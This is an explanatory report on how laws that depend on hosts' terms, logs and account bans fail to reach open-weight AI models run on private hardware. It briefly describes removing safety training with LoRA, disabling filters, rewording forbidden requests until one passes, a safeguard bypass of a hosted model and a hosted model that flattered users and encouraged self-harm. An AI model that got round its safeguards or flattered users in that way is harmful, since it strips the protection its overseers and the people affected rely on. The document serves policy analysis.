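# How laws that rely on terms of service apply to open-weight AI models run on a user's own hardware

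## What changes when a model runs on the user's own hardware?

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone may download and run. Most people instead use AI through an account with a company such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), which runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answers. Much of the law and enforcement against AI misuse relies on that company's contract with its users, its records, its knowledge of who they are, and its power to end their access. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, no such company is involved. The person is still subject to the law, and fraud, for example, remains a crime whatever software helped with it. But many of the rules depend on the company to detect and prove misuse, and some legal duties exist only when there is such a company.

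### Weights, inference and hosting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connections in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The trained weights are stored as a set of large files. To run the model, a process called inference, a computer loads the weights, takes an input (the prompt) and computes an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. This requires the weights, a program to run them, and enough memory and processing power, usually on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Anyone who has these can run the model, and the computation is the same on the user's own computer as in a data centre.

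A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it through an account, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). If the company also keeps the weights to itself, the model is closed. A self-run model is an open-weight model that users run on hardware they control. The same open-weight model can be hosted for some users and self-run by others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, can still sell access through its own API and subscriptions.

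How much a private user can do depends on the hardware. *DTScribe* (2026), a software-engineering project, ran its model on a consumer GPU with 8 GB of memory. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) used compressed versions of the open models Qwen and Gemma on a desktop with a high-end gaming card. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but they don't fit on a gaming card. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve. A person who wants to use one of those will often have to rely on a company's hardware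 instead of their own.

Users can also change the weights they download. Fine-tuning is further training that alters a released model's behaviour, for good purposes (better legal drafting, a neglected language) or bad ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. Full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin ones, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. That makes 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer, and they fit in a small add-on file that people can share separately from the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early demonstration in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under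 $200 of computing. Few users need to do this themselves. As Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download and run.

### What a host supplies to the law

A company that hosts a model usually has a contract with the user, a record of use, a way to identify the user, and the ability to cut off access. These are separate things, which is easy to miss because they usually come together.

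Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a hosted service, and they normally come with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company looks for violations with automated systems and human review, and may respond by restricting content or by limiting, suspending or terminating access. The host can therefore act on a breach of its own rules without waiting for a court to find a crime. A developer instead releases downloadable weights under a model licence, which grants permission to use them and may set conditions. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that these licences are increasingly customised and may include their own acceptable use restrictions. A licence can therefore forbid the same uses as a host's terms, but how far anyone can enforce it against a private user is a separate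 question.

The record of a hosted model's use is the host's logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. When a user on a consumer plan deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, however, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Some business customers can get approval for "zero data retention". Even then, OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and holds suspected images for manual review.

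Logs also help a host detect attacks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including for most organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says a host can spot some attacks only by looking at many requests together, because a single prompt may look harmless. For instance, someone might reword one forbidden request hundreds of times until a version gets through.

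Account identity is what the provider knows about who is behind an account. This may be only an email address, but Anthropic now asks some users for a government identity document and a selfie. TechRadar quoted Anthropic's reason: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." An outside verification company, Persona, collects and holds the document and selfie.

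A company that hosts a model can suspend a single user, and it can change or withdraw the model for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

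### Five arrangements

At least three other ways to use a model, all with open weights, fall between the closed hosted model and the private computer. In each, somebody still holds some of what a host holds.

| Arrangement | Contract | Record | Identity | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted model | Developer's terms of service and acceptable use policy | Developer's logs; sometimes a cloud company's | Developer's account data, from an email address to an identity document | Developer can suspend the user and patch or withdraw the model |
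| Open weights served by an inference host | Host's terms; the model licence also applies | Host's logs, if it keeps any and can read them | Host's account and payment data, possibly very thin | Host can close the account or drop the model; the developer cannot |
| Open weights on rented cloud GPUs | Cloud company's terms with the renter; model licence | Cloud company: billing and machine use. Renter: prompts and outputs | Cloud company's customer account | Cloud company can stop the machine; the renter can move the weights elsewhere |
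| Third party's website or app built on open weights | The app's terms, if it has any; behind them, a host's or cloud company's terms with the app's operator | Whatever the operator chooses to log | The app's account, if it requires one; companies further back may know only the operator | Operator can bar the user; a host or cloud company can cut off the whole app |
| Open weights on a private computer | Model licence only | Only what the user's own machine keeps | Nobody | Nobody |

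An inference host is a company that runs open-weight models for customers. Legally, it can closely resemble OpenAI or Anthropic, with terms, accounts and logs. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues the large vendors' controls, which on Google's cloud include ways to gate and revoke access to open models by organisation or project. But a host need not have all of these features. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, describes a host called Maple AI that runs models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip meant to keep even the host from reading what customers type. Maple accepts Bitcoin, so a careful customer can stay anonymous, and it offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without its cyber safeguards. Maple still has a contract with its customers and can close their accounts, but it would have little to give an investigator who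 asked what a customer had typed.

When a customer rents GPUs, the customer brings the weights and the software, and the cloud company supplies the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) describes this division for AI companies that rent. They control the software, while the cloud company owns and operates the servers. An individual who rents one machine for an afternoon is in much the same position. The cloud company knows who pays and how heavily the machine is used, and it can switch the machine off. It would not ordinarily see a prompt, but because it physically controls the hardware, that separation depends partly on practice and contract.

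The website or app case involves the most parties. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues that open weights "unbundle" control, so that the developer, the repository, the fine-tuner, the product builder and the user each hold a piece of it. The product builder's piece matters most here, because the builder decides what gets logged. A host behind the app may see only requests from one business customer and not know which member of the public typed what. The same gap exists with closed models. OpenAI, for example, makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

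Only running the model on a private computer removes every intermediary at the moment of use. In news and policy papers, "open-weight misuse" often refers to one of the three middle arrangements. For example, a website that sells fake nude images generated with an open-weight model has an operator, probably a payment processor, and a host or cloud company. Calling that a problem of unaccountable private computing would be factually wrong and would lead to the wrong legal tool.

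Even when a model runs on a private computer, companies are involved at earlier stages. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) stresses that local users depend on model registries, above all Hugging Face, and on the programs that load and run the files. Some of the software may also not be fully local. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that Ollama, a popular program known for running models at home, can also send requests to models in the cloud, and a user who does that is again relying on a host.

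### One forbidden request, two routes

Suppose a man asks a hosted AI service to turn an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a fake nude. Suppose also that the host's acceptable use policy forbids such non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

1. He opens an account, accepts the terms and perhaps enters a payment card. The host can turn him away or ask for identification.
2. He uploads the photograph with an instruction. Both reach the host's servers, where an input filter can block them. A scan for CSAM would not catch a picture of an adult, but a classifier that reads the instruction might.
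3. The model processes the request. Its safety training may lead it to refuse.
4. If it does produce a picture, an output filter can stop the picture before he receives it.
5. The host logs the exchange. If he tries twenty rewordings, the log has twenty attempts in a row under one account.
6. An automated flag can bring in a human reviewer, who can suspend him. Police or the colleague's lawyers may later be able to obtain whatever the host still holds.

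None of these steps is certain to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. But at each step, someone other than the user has a chance to see or stop what is happening.

On a private computer the sequence is different.

1. He downloads an image model. The registry can observe a download, and could have removed the model beforehand, but it cannot observe what he wants it for. If he copies the files from a friend's drive, there is no registry at all.
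2. He installs a program to run the model, and perhaps a LoRA file made for this kind of picture. Any filter that came with the model is, in the judgement of Casper and colleagues, trivial to disable.
3. He loads the photograph and types the instruction. Neither leaves the machine.
4. The model may refuse, because safety training is part of the weights. This is the one safeguard that survived the download. He can rephrase as often as he likes with nobody counting, or swap in a version that no longer refuses.
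5. The picture lands on his disk. Tse and colleagues point out that a local user can also strip out or simply not run the labelling that marks a picture as AI-generated.
6. If he sends the picture to anyone or posts it, other people and other companies come in. If he never does, it may take a search of his computer for anyone to find out.

When a model runs on the user's own hardware, an outsider can intervene when the weights are released, when they are downloaded, or after the picture exists, but not between the prompt and the finished picture. Removing models from registries has some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but acknowledges that motivated ones can find copies elsewhere.

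### Why people run models privately

Most reasons for running a model without a host are unrelated to misuse. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) attributes adoption to lower costs, data privacy and greater control.

The most obvious change is confidentiality. Users of a hosted model must send their data to somebody else, which a law firm or clinic may not be free to do. The queuing-network researchers had health services in mind, where data rules can restrict the use of outside AI systems. Local models also work without a reliable internet connection. Cooley reports that fees for hosted models are rising and that many everyday tasks do not need the strongest model.

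Running a model on their own hardware also makes users independent of the supplier, who can change the price, the terms or the model itself. The supplier's government can restrict access too. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that in June 2026 the United States allowed only citizens to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 a day after the restriction. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists under authoritarian rule need open-weight models. The same kind of log that helps prosecutors in one country could help the secret police find activists in another.

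Cooley notes that a company running its own model becomes responsible for access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content, and may have no supplier to indemnify it if the outputs cause harm. A hospital that does this properly will have staff accounts, logs and an administrator who can block users, so it does most of what a hosting provider would do. An individual at home has no reason to set up these controls.

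## How is misuse of a hosted model traced, stopped and taken to court?

The man who reworded a forbidden request twenty times on a hosted service left twenty log entries under one account. Those entries have no legal effect by themselves. The host first has to notice the misuse, and will then normally suspend the account under its terms of service. It may then report the matter to the authorities, and someone has to preserve the logs. Investigators obtain the logs, usually with a warrant, and a prosecutor brings charges, or the host or a victim sues. The order can vary, and most cases probably end when the account is suspended.

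### Detection and suspension

Hosts find misuse through automated classifiers, human investigators and sometimes outside tips. Misuse can be hard to detect because even a whole conversation can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played most of the matches offered to users, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The model's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the conversations showed neither the deception nor the payments. The operators also used other companies' models for tasks such as making the profile pictures, so each host saw only part of the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

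A host's power to ban a user comes from the contract between them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. The terms made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, and users who failed could lose their accounts. Pandit and colleagues object that users can't reliably do this because they can't see or control how the model works. The objection is reasonable, though such broad terms also let a host act quickly.

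### Reporting misuse and preserving the evidence

US federal law (section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code) requires a host that gains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to police. A first knowing and wilful failure to report carries a fine of up to $850,000 for a host with at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 for a smaller one. The host may choose whether to include details that identify the user, such as an email or IP address.

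A provider's duty to report under section 2258A begins when it knows of illegal material. Under subsection (f), providers do not have to monitor their users or scan for such material. The reason is constitutional, because if the government compelled a company to search its users' files, a court could treat the company as a government agent, and the defence could ask the court to exclude anything the company found without a warrant. OpenAI's scanning of image inputs therefore goes beyond what the section requires, and a host that chose not to scan would have much less to report.

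Section 2258A doesn't cover hacking, ordinary fraud or fake nudes of adults. In those cases, the host mostly decides what to tell the authorities. Anthropic, for example, says it shares intelligence with them "where appropriate".

Providers also have to keep evidence long enough for investigators to collect it. A provider that reports CSAM must preserve the reported material for a year under section 2258A. For other crimes, investigators can send a preservation request without a judge's approval under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that governs access to records held by communications companies. The provider must then keep what it has for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90.

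But a preservation request can't recover a log that the host has already deleted. Suppose the colleague discovers the fake nude six weeks after the man made it and goes to the police that day. If the service he used keeps logs for 30 days and no automated system flagged him, the host probably deleted the record of his prompts before anyone could ask for it.

### Obtaining the prompts

Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account records, such as a name, address, login times and means of payment. They need a court order for other records about the account and, in practice, a warrant for the contents of communications. A judge grants a warrant only on probable cause.

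Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a conversation with a chatbot is a "communication" even though only one party is human. For over 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although a machine is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as contents. On this reasoning, prompts and replies are contents too, and AI companies fall into at least one of the Act's two categories of provider, electronic communication services and remote computing services. Section 2258A uses the same two categories, so the classification also matters for CSAM reports.

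The argument is persuasive, though Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the law on access to these records as unsettled. Pfefferkorn's evidence that the federal government agrees is fairly weak. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the wording from an old application for emails. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

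The OpenAI warrant is the first known federal warrant for a chatbot user's data. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as U.S. v. Hoehner, in the District of Maine. Investigators had been searching since 2019 for a person they suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums, according to heise online's *Precedent*. Some of the forums contained CSAM.

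Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes a criminal investigation in which a suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and some of the replies. Investigators usually know who the person is and want the prompts, but here they had the prompts and needed to identify the person. They asked OpenAI for the names, addresses and payment data behind the account that had entered those prompts, and for its other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. The authorities have arrested a suspect, but the contents of the spreadsheet aren't public, so it is hard to know how much it helped.

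Such requests were still rare in the latest figures Pfefferkorn had. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. When she wrote in October 2025, ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users.

### What Anthropic's bans show

The most detailed public account of banned users comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Because these scores are added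 rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware still scores points when there is no known victim.

Most of these 832 users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

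These figures cover only misuse that Anthropic caught. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The score measures how concerning a user's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

The dating-app case comes from Anthropic's later threat report, published in September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The report covers only the most notable cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. The cases also illustrate how much a host can reconstruct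 from its own records. In one, Anthropic traced an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations to a Chinese-speaking group, and worked out that two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security company.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring. When the users were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, the company also contacted government authorities and the victims. A host can do little more on its own authority. It can't arrest anyone, and if the users are in a country that won't prosecute them, a ban may be the only consequence they face.

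### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

A host can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network gathered exposed customer credentials and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. They then resold the access, with instructions for making harmful material such as nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

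Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in the Eastern District of Virginia, alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. Its federal claims rest on four statutes:

- the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law;
- the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for getting around technical protections;
- the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks;
- the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, for running a criminal enterprise.

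Microsoft added two claims under Virginia law, for trespass to chattels (here, interfering with its computers) and for interfering with contracts. It didn't list a plain claim for breach of its terms of service. The defendants had allegedly used other customers' keys to get in, so the natural complaint was that they had broken in. Microsoft used the terms mainly as its standard for calling the images harmful. It even sued three users for unlawful access who, by its own account, hadn't made anything that broke the terms.

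Running the model on company servers also helped Microsoft sue people abroad. Microsoft argues in its complaint that the court has jurisdiction because the defendants relied on computers and internet domain services in Virginia and elsewhere in the United States.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. When the filings became public in January 2025, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. The next month Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals.

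Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, records a court order in this case and the seizure of the domains used to sell access. It mentions no damages, arrests or convictions, though it records prison sentences in Egypt after a different case. On the public evidence, the suit shut down a service and exposed some of the people behind it, which is more than a ban achieves, but it did not lead to a judgment against them.

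### Switching a model off for everyone

A ban removes one user. In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to remove two models from all of its users at once.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small number of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the directive required a licence before Anthropic could export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the restriction applied even to the company's own foreign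 employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an email address or payment card doesn't show it. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests.

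On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to report serious ways around their safeguards promptly.

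It isn't clear whether or how the problem of access by foreign nationals was solved. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the changes made to address it were unknown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. The government could also impose restrictions again, a risk that Fortune (2026) described as hanging over Anthropic's plans to go public.

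### Where enforcement fails

The person using a hosted model often isn't the account's owner, which makes enforcement through the host harder. Criminals steal and trade API keys, the codes that let programs use a customer's account. When someone attacks a company using a stolen key, the host's log points to the account of the customer it was stolen from, so investigators who follow the log first reach another victim. Anthropic describes a lone activist who used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media.

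Anthropic's distillation cases show users breaking the terms on a much larger scale. Distillation can be a legitimate way to train a smaller model, but Anthropic doesn't allow outsiders to do it covertly with Claude, and it doesn't offer Claude in China. It accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly distilling Claude anyway, through resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. Anthropic made all the attributions itself, and says it has high confidence in them.

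| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Fraudulent or proxy accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak; one pool of nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
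| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The operation that Anthropic links to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests several labs were buying access from the same resellers.

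Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* includes no reply from those companies. It reports that, earlier the same week, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" illegal distillation. The agencies' accusation supports Anthropic's general charge but not its numbers.

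Even if every figure is right, a ban did little more to the operators than make them open new accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. These measures make evasion harder, but the person or company behind an account still faces no legal penalty unless somebody sues or prosecutes.

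Better enforcement would also reduce honest users' privacy. A host that keeps more logs for longer can catch more misuse and answer more warrants, but nearly all of those logs are about people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic admitted that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers". Investigating abuse can also expose the data of people who never chose to deal with the host. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that its investigators therefore saw data including live passwords and surveillance footage of a person being tracked in Chengdu.

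The prompt-based warrant in the Maine case concerned a single user, whom the prompts and long replies identified almost uniquely, and Pfefferkorn thinks it was properly limited. But if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a certain prompt, it can presumably also list every account that entered a more common one. Police have used warrants of this broader kind to get location data and search terms from Google. These warrants cover people whom nobody had reason to suspect. For example, someone who looked up the address of a house that later burned down might be the arsonist or a delivery driver. Google eventually changed how it stored location histories so that it could no longer answer such warrants for location data. An AI company could do something similar with prompts, which would give its users more privacy but make future investigations harder.

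### What disappears on a private computer

With a self-run model, no host monitors for misuse and there is no account to suspend. A private person using a model at home isn't a provider under section 2258A, so they have no duty to report under it. There is also no company to which investigators can send a preservation request or a demand for the prompts under the Stored Communications Act.

Microsoft would also have had no claim if the members of Storm-2139 had generated the same images with an open-weight model on their own machines, because they wouldn't have needed anyone's keys or servers. The celebrities might still have had claims against them. An order like the one in June could stop a developer from distributing more copies of a model, but it couldn't switch off the copies that people already had.

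If the suspect in the Maine case had sent the same prompts to a model at home, the suspect could still have boasted about them to the undercover agent, but there would have been no account for a warrant to identify. Investigators would have had to find the suspect some other way before they could search the computer for any record it had kept.

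## Which statutes assume that a company sets terms or runs the service?

A law can fail to constrain a self-run model in two ways. Its wording may not cover the situation, for instance because it puts a duty on the "operator" of a service and a person alone at home isn't one. Or the wording may cover the situation, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach. A legislature can fix the first problem by amending the law, but an amendment does much less for the second because it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

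The meaning of three American statutes has depended partly on terms that companies set: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. The labelling rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act and companion-chatbot laws such as California's SB 243 instead put duties on whoever supplies or operates a system.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it sued Storm-2139. Under the Act's broadest provision, section 1030(a)(2) of title 18, a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information. The first covers an outsider who has no right to use the machine, and the second covers someone who may use it but gets or changes information that they have no right to get or change. Victims who suffer enough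 loss can also sue.

For years, many courts read the second phrase broadly. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that a visitor who was free to use a website could "exceed" that access by doing something its terms of service prohibited. A website's owner could therefore change what counted as a federal offence by rewriting the terms. On that reading, anyone who typed a request that a hosted model's terms prohibited might have committed a federal offence.

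The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to get that information from the database, even for an improper reason. The test is whether the relevant part of the computer is open to the person.

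The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data company, kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can view without logging in. It was deciding only whether to keep a preliminary injunction in place, so the ruling wasn't final. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so the same conduct can break a contract even if it isn't hacking.

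A man who uses his own account to ask a hosted service for a fake nude of a colleague breaks the terms, but he reaches nothing that his account doesn't open to him. The members of Storm-2139 allegedly got in with other customers' keys, which is still access without authorization. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is a harder case. Henderson and Lemley read *Van Buren* as ruling out any claim that rests only on a public website's terms, which is probably right for ordinary users. But the Court expressly left open, in a footnote, whether contracts and policies can close off part of a computer or whether only technical barriers can, and a banned user has had a much clearer warning than a clause deep in the terms of service.

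Some scholars have argued that a user who tricks a model past its safety training might also break the Act, since the trick gives access to a part of the model that was closed off. Henderson and Lemley think this argument goes too far. The user has rephrased a question and the model has answered it, without the user faking a password or getting around any code that controls access.

The argument is weaker still on a private computer, because the user is accessing their own machine with their own permission. Henderson and Lemley consider a developer that releases an image model with a filter for explicit content, and a user who removes the filter and makes non-consensual intimate imagery. They conclude that the developer would have no claim under the Act, since the user already lawfully holds everything the filter was protecting. They say the same of someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals.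 The developer has handed over the entire model, and researchers can inspect which weights produce the refusals.

So the Act fails here on its wording. That is hardly a flaw, since Congress wrote it to protect other people's computers.

Two other claims that Microsoft used wouldn't help the developer of an open-weight model either. A claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act would fail because a person who downloads open weights has no technical lock to break. In 2024 the US Copyright Office also took the position that neither bypassing a model's guardrails nor fine-tuning around them is circumvention under that Act. For trespass to chattels, a plaintiff in California has to show an injury to its property or to its legal interest in it, as Henderson and Lemley note from the state supreme court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi*, but a person running a model at home doesn't touch the developer's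 servers.

The Act does apply when someone uses a self-run model to attack another computer. Breaking into a hospital's network is access without authorization whether the attacker wrote the code by hand, got it from Claude or generated it on a gaming PC. A separate part of the Act covers sending code that intentionally damages a computer. Enforcement is harder because investigators can't get a record of the attacker's prompts from a host, but it is still possible because the hospital has its own logs of the break-in.

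### Colorado's "accepted use policy"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. The Act excluded systems that communicate with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations and answer questions, provided that they were subject to an "accepted use policy" prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content. A chatbot's legal status therefore depended partly on a policy that a private company had written.

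Hosted chatbots could easily meet this condition, because the large providers all have such policies. Whether a self-run model met it depended on the licence. Meta, for example, attached an acceptable use policy to its open-weight Llama 3.2, but other developers release weights under standard open-source licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that don't list forbidden uses. Two people could therefore run near-identical chatbots at home, and only one would be "subject to" a policy. The 2024 wording also didn't require anyone to enforce the policy.

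In practice, having a policy made very little difference. The exclusion stopped applying whenever the chatbot made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither wasn't high-risk to begin with. With or without a policy, the main duties applied to a chatbot that ranked applicants for a flat but not to one that suggested recipes.

The Act's duties on users of high-risk systems also applied only to people doing business in Colorado, so a private individual chatting with a model at home had none. A landlord who ranked applicants with a model run on their own hardware had the same duties as one who used a hosted service, though a rejected applicant would have had more trouble proving that AI was involved.

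The exclusion shows how a statute can depend on private terms. But Colorado postponed the Act in 2025 and changed it in 2026, so the 2024 wording isn't safe to cite as current law. Anyone relying on the exclusion would need to check whether the amended text still contains it.

### California's licence clause

California went further and made the licence part of the enforcement system. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, requires providers of generative AI to put a hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", in the images, video and audio that their systems make, but not in text. Where technically feasible, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

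A provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider discovered that a licensee had removed that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley criticise the clause for relying on licences that may not be enforceable.

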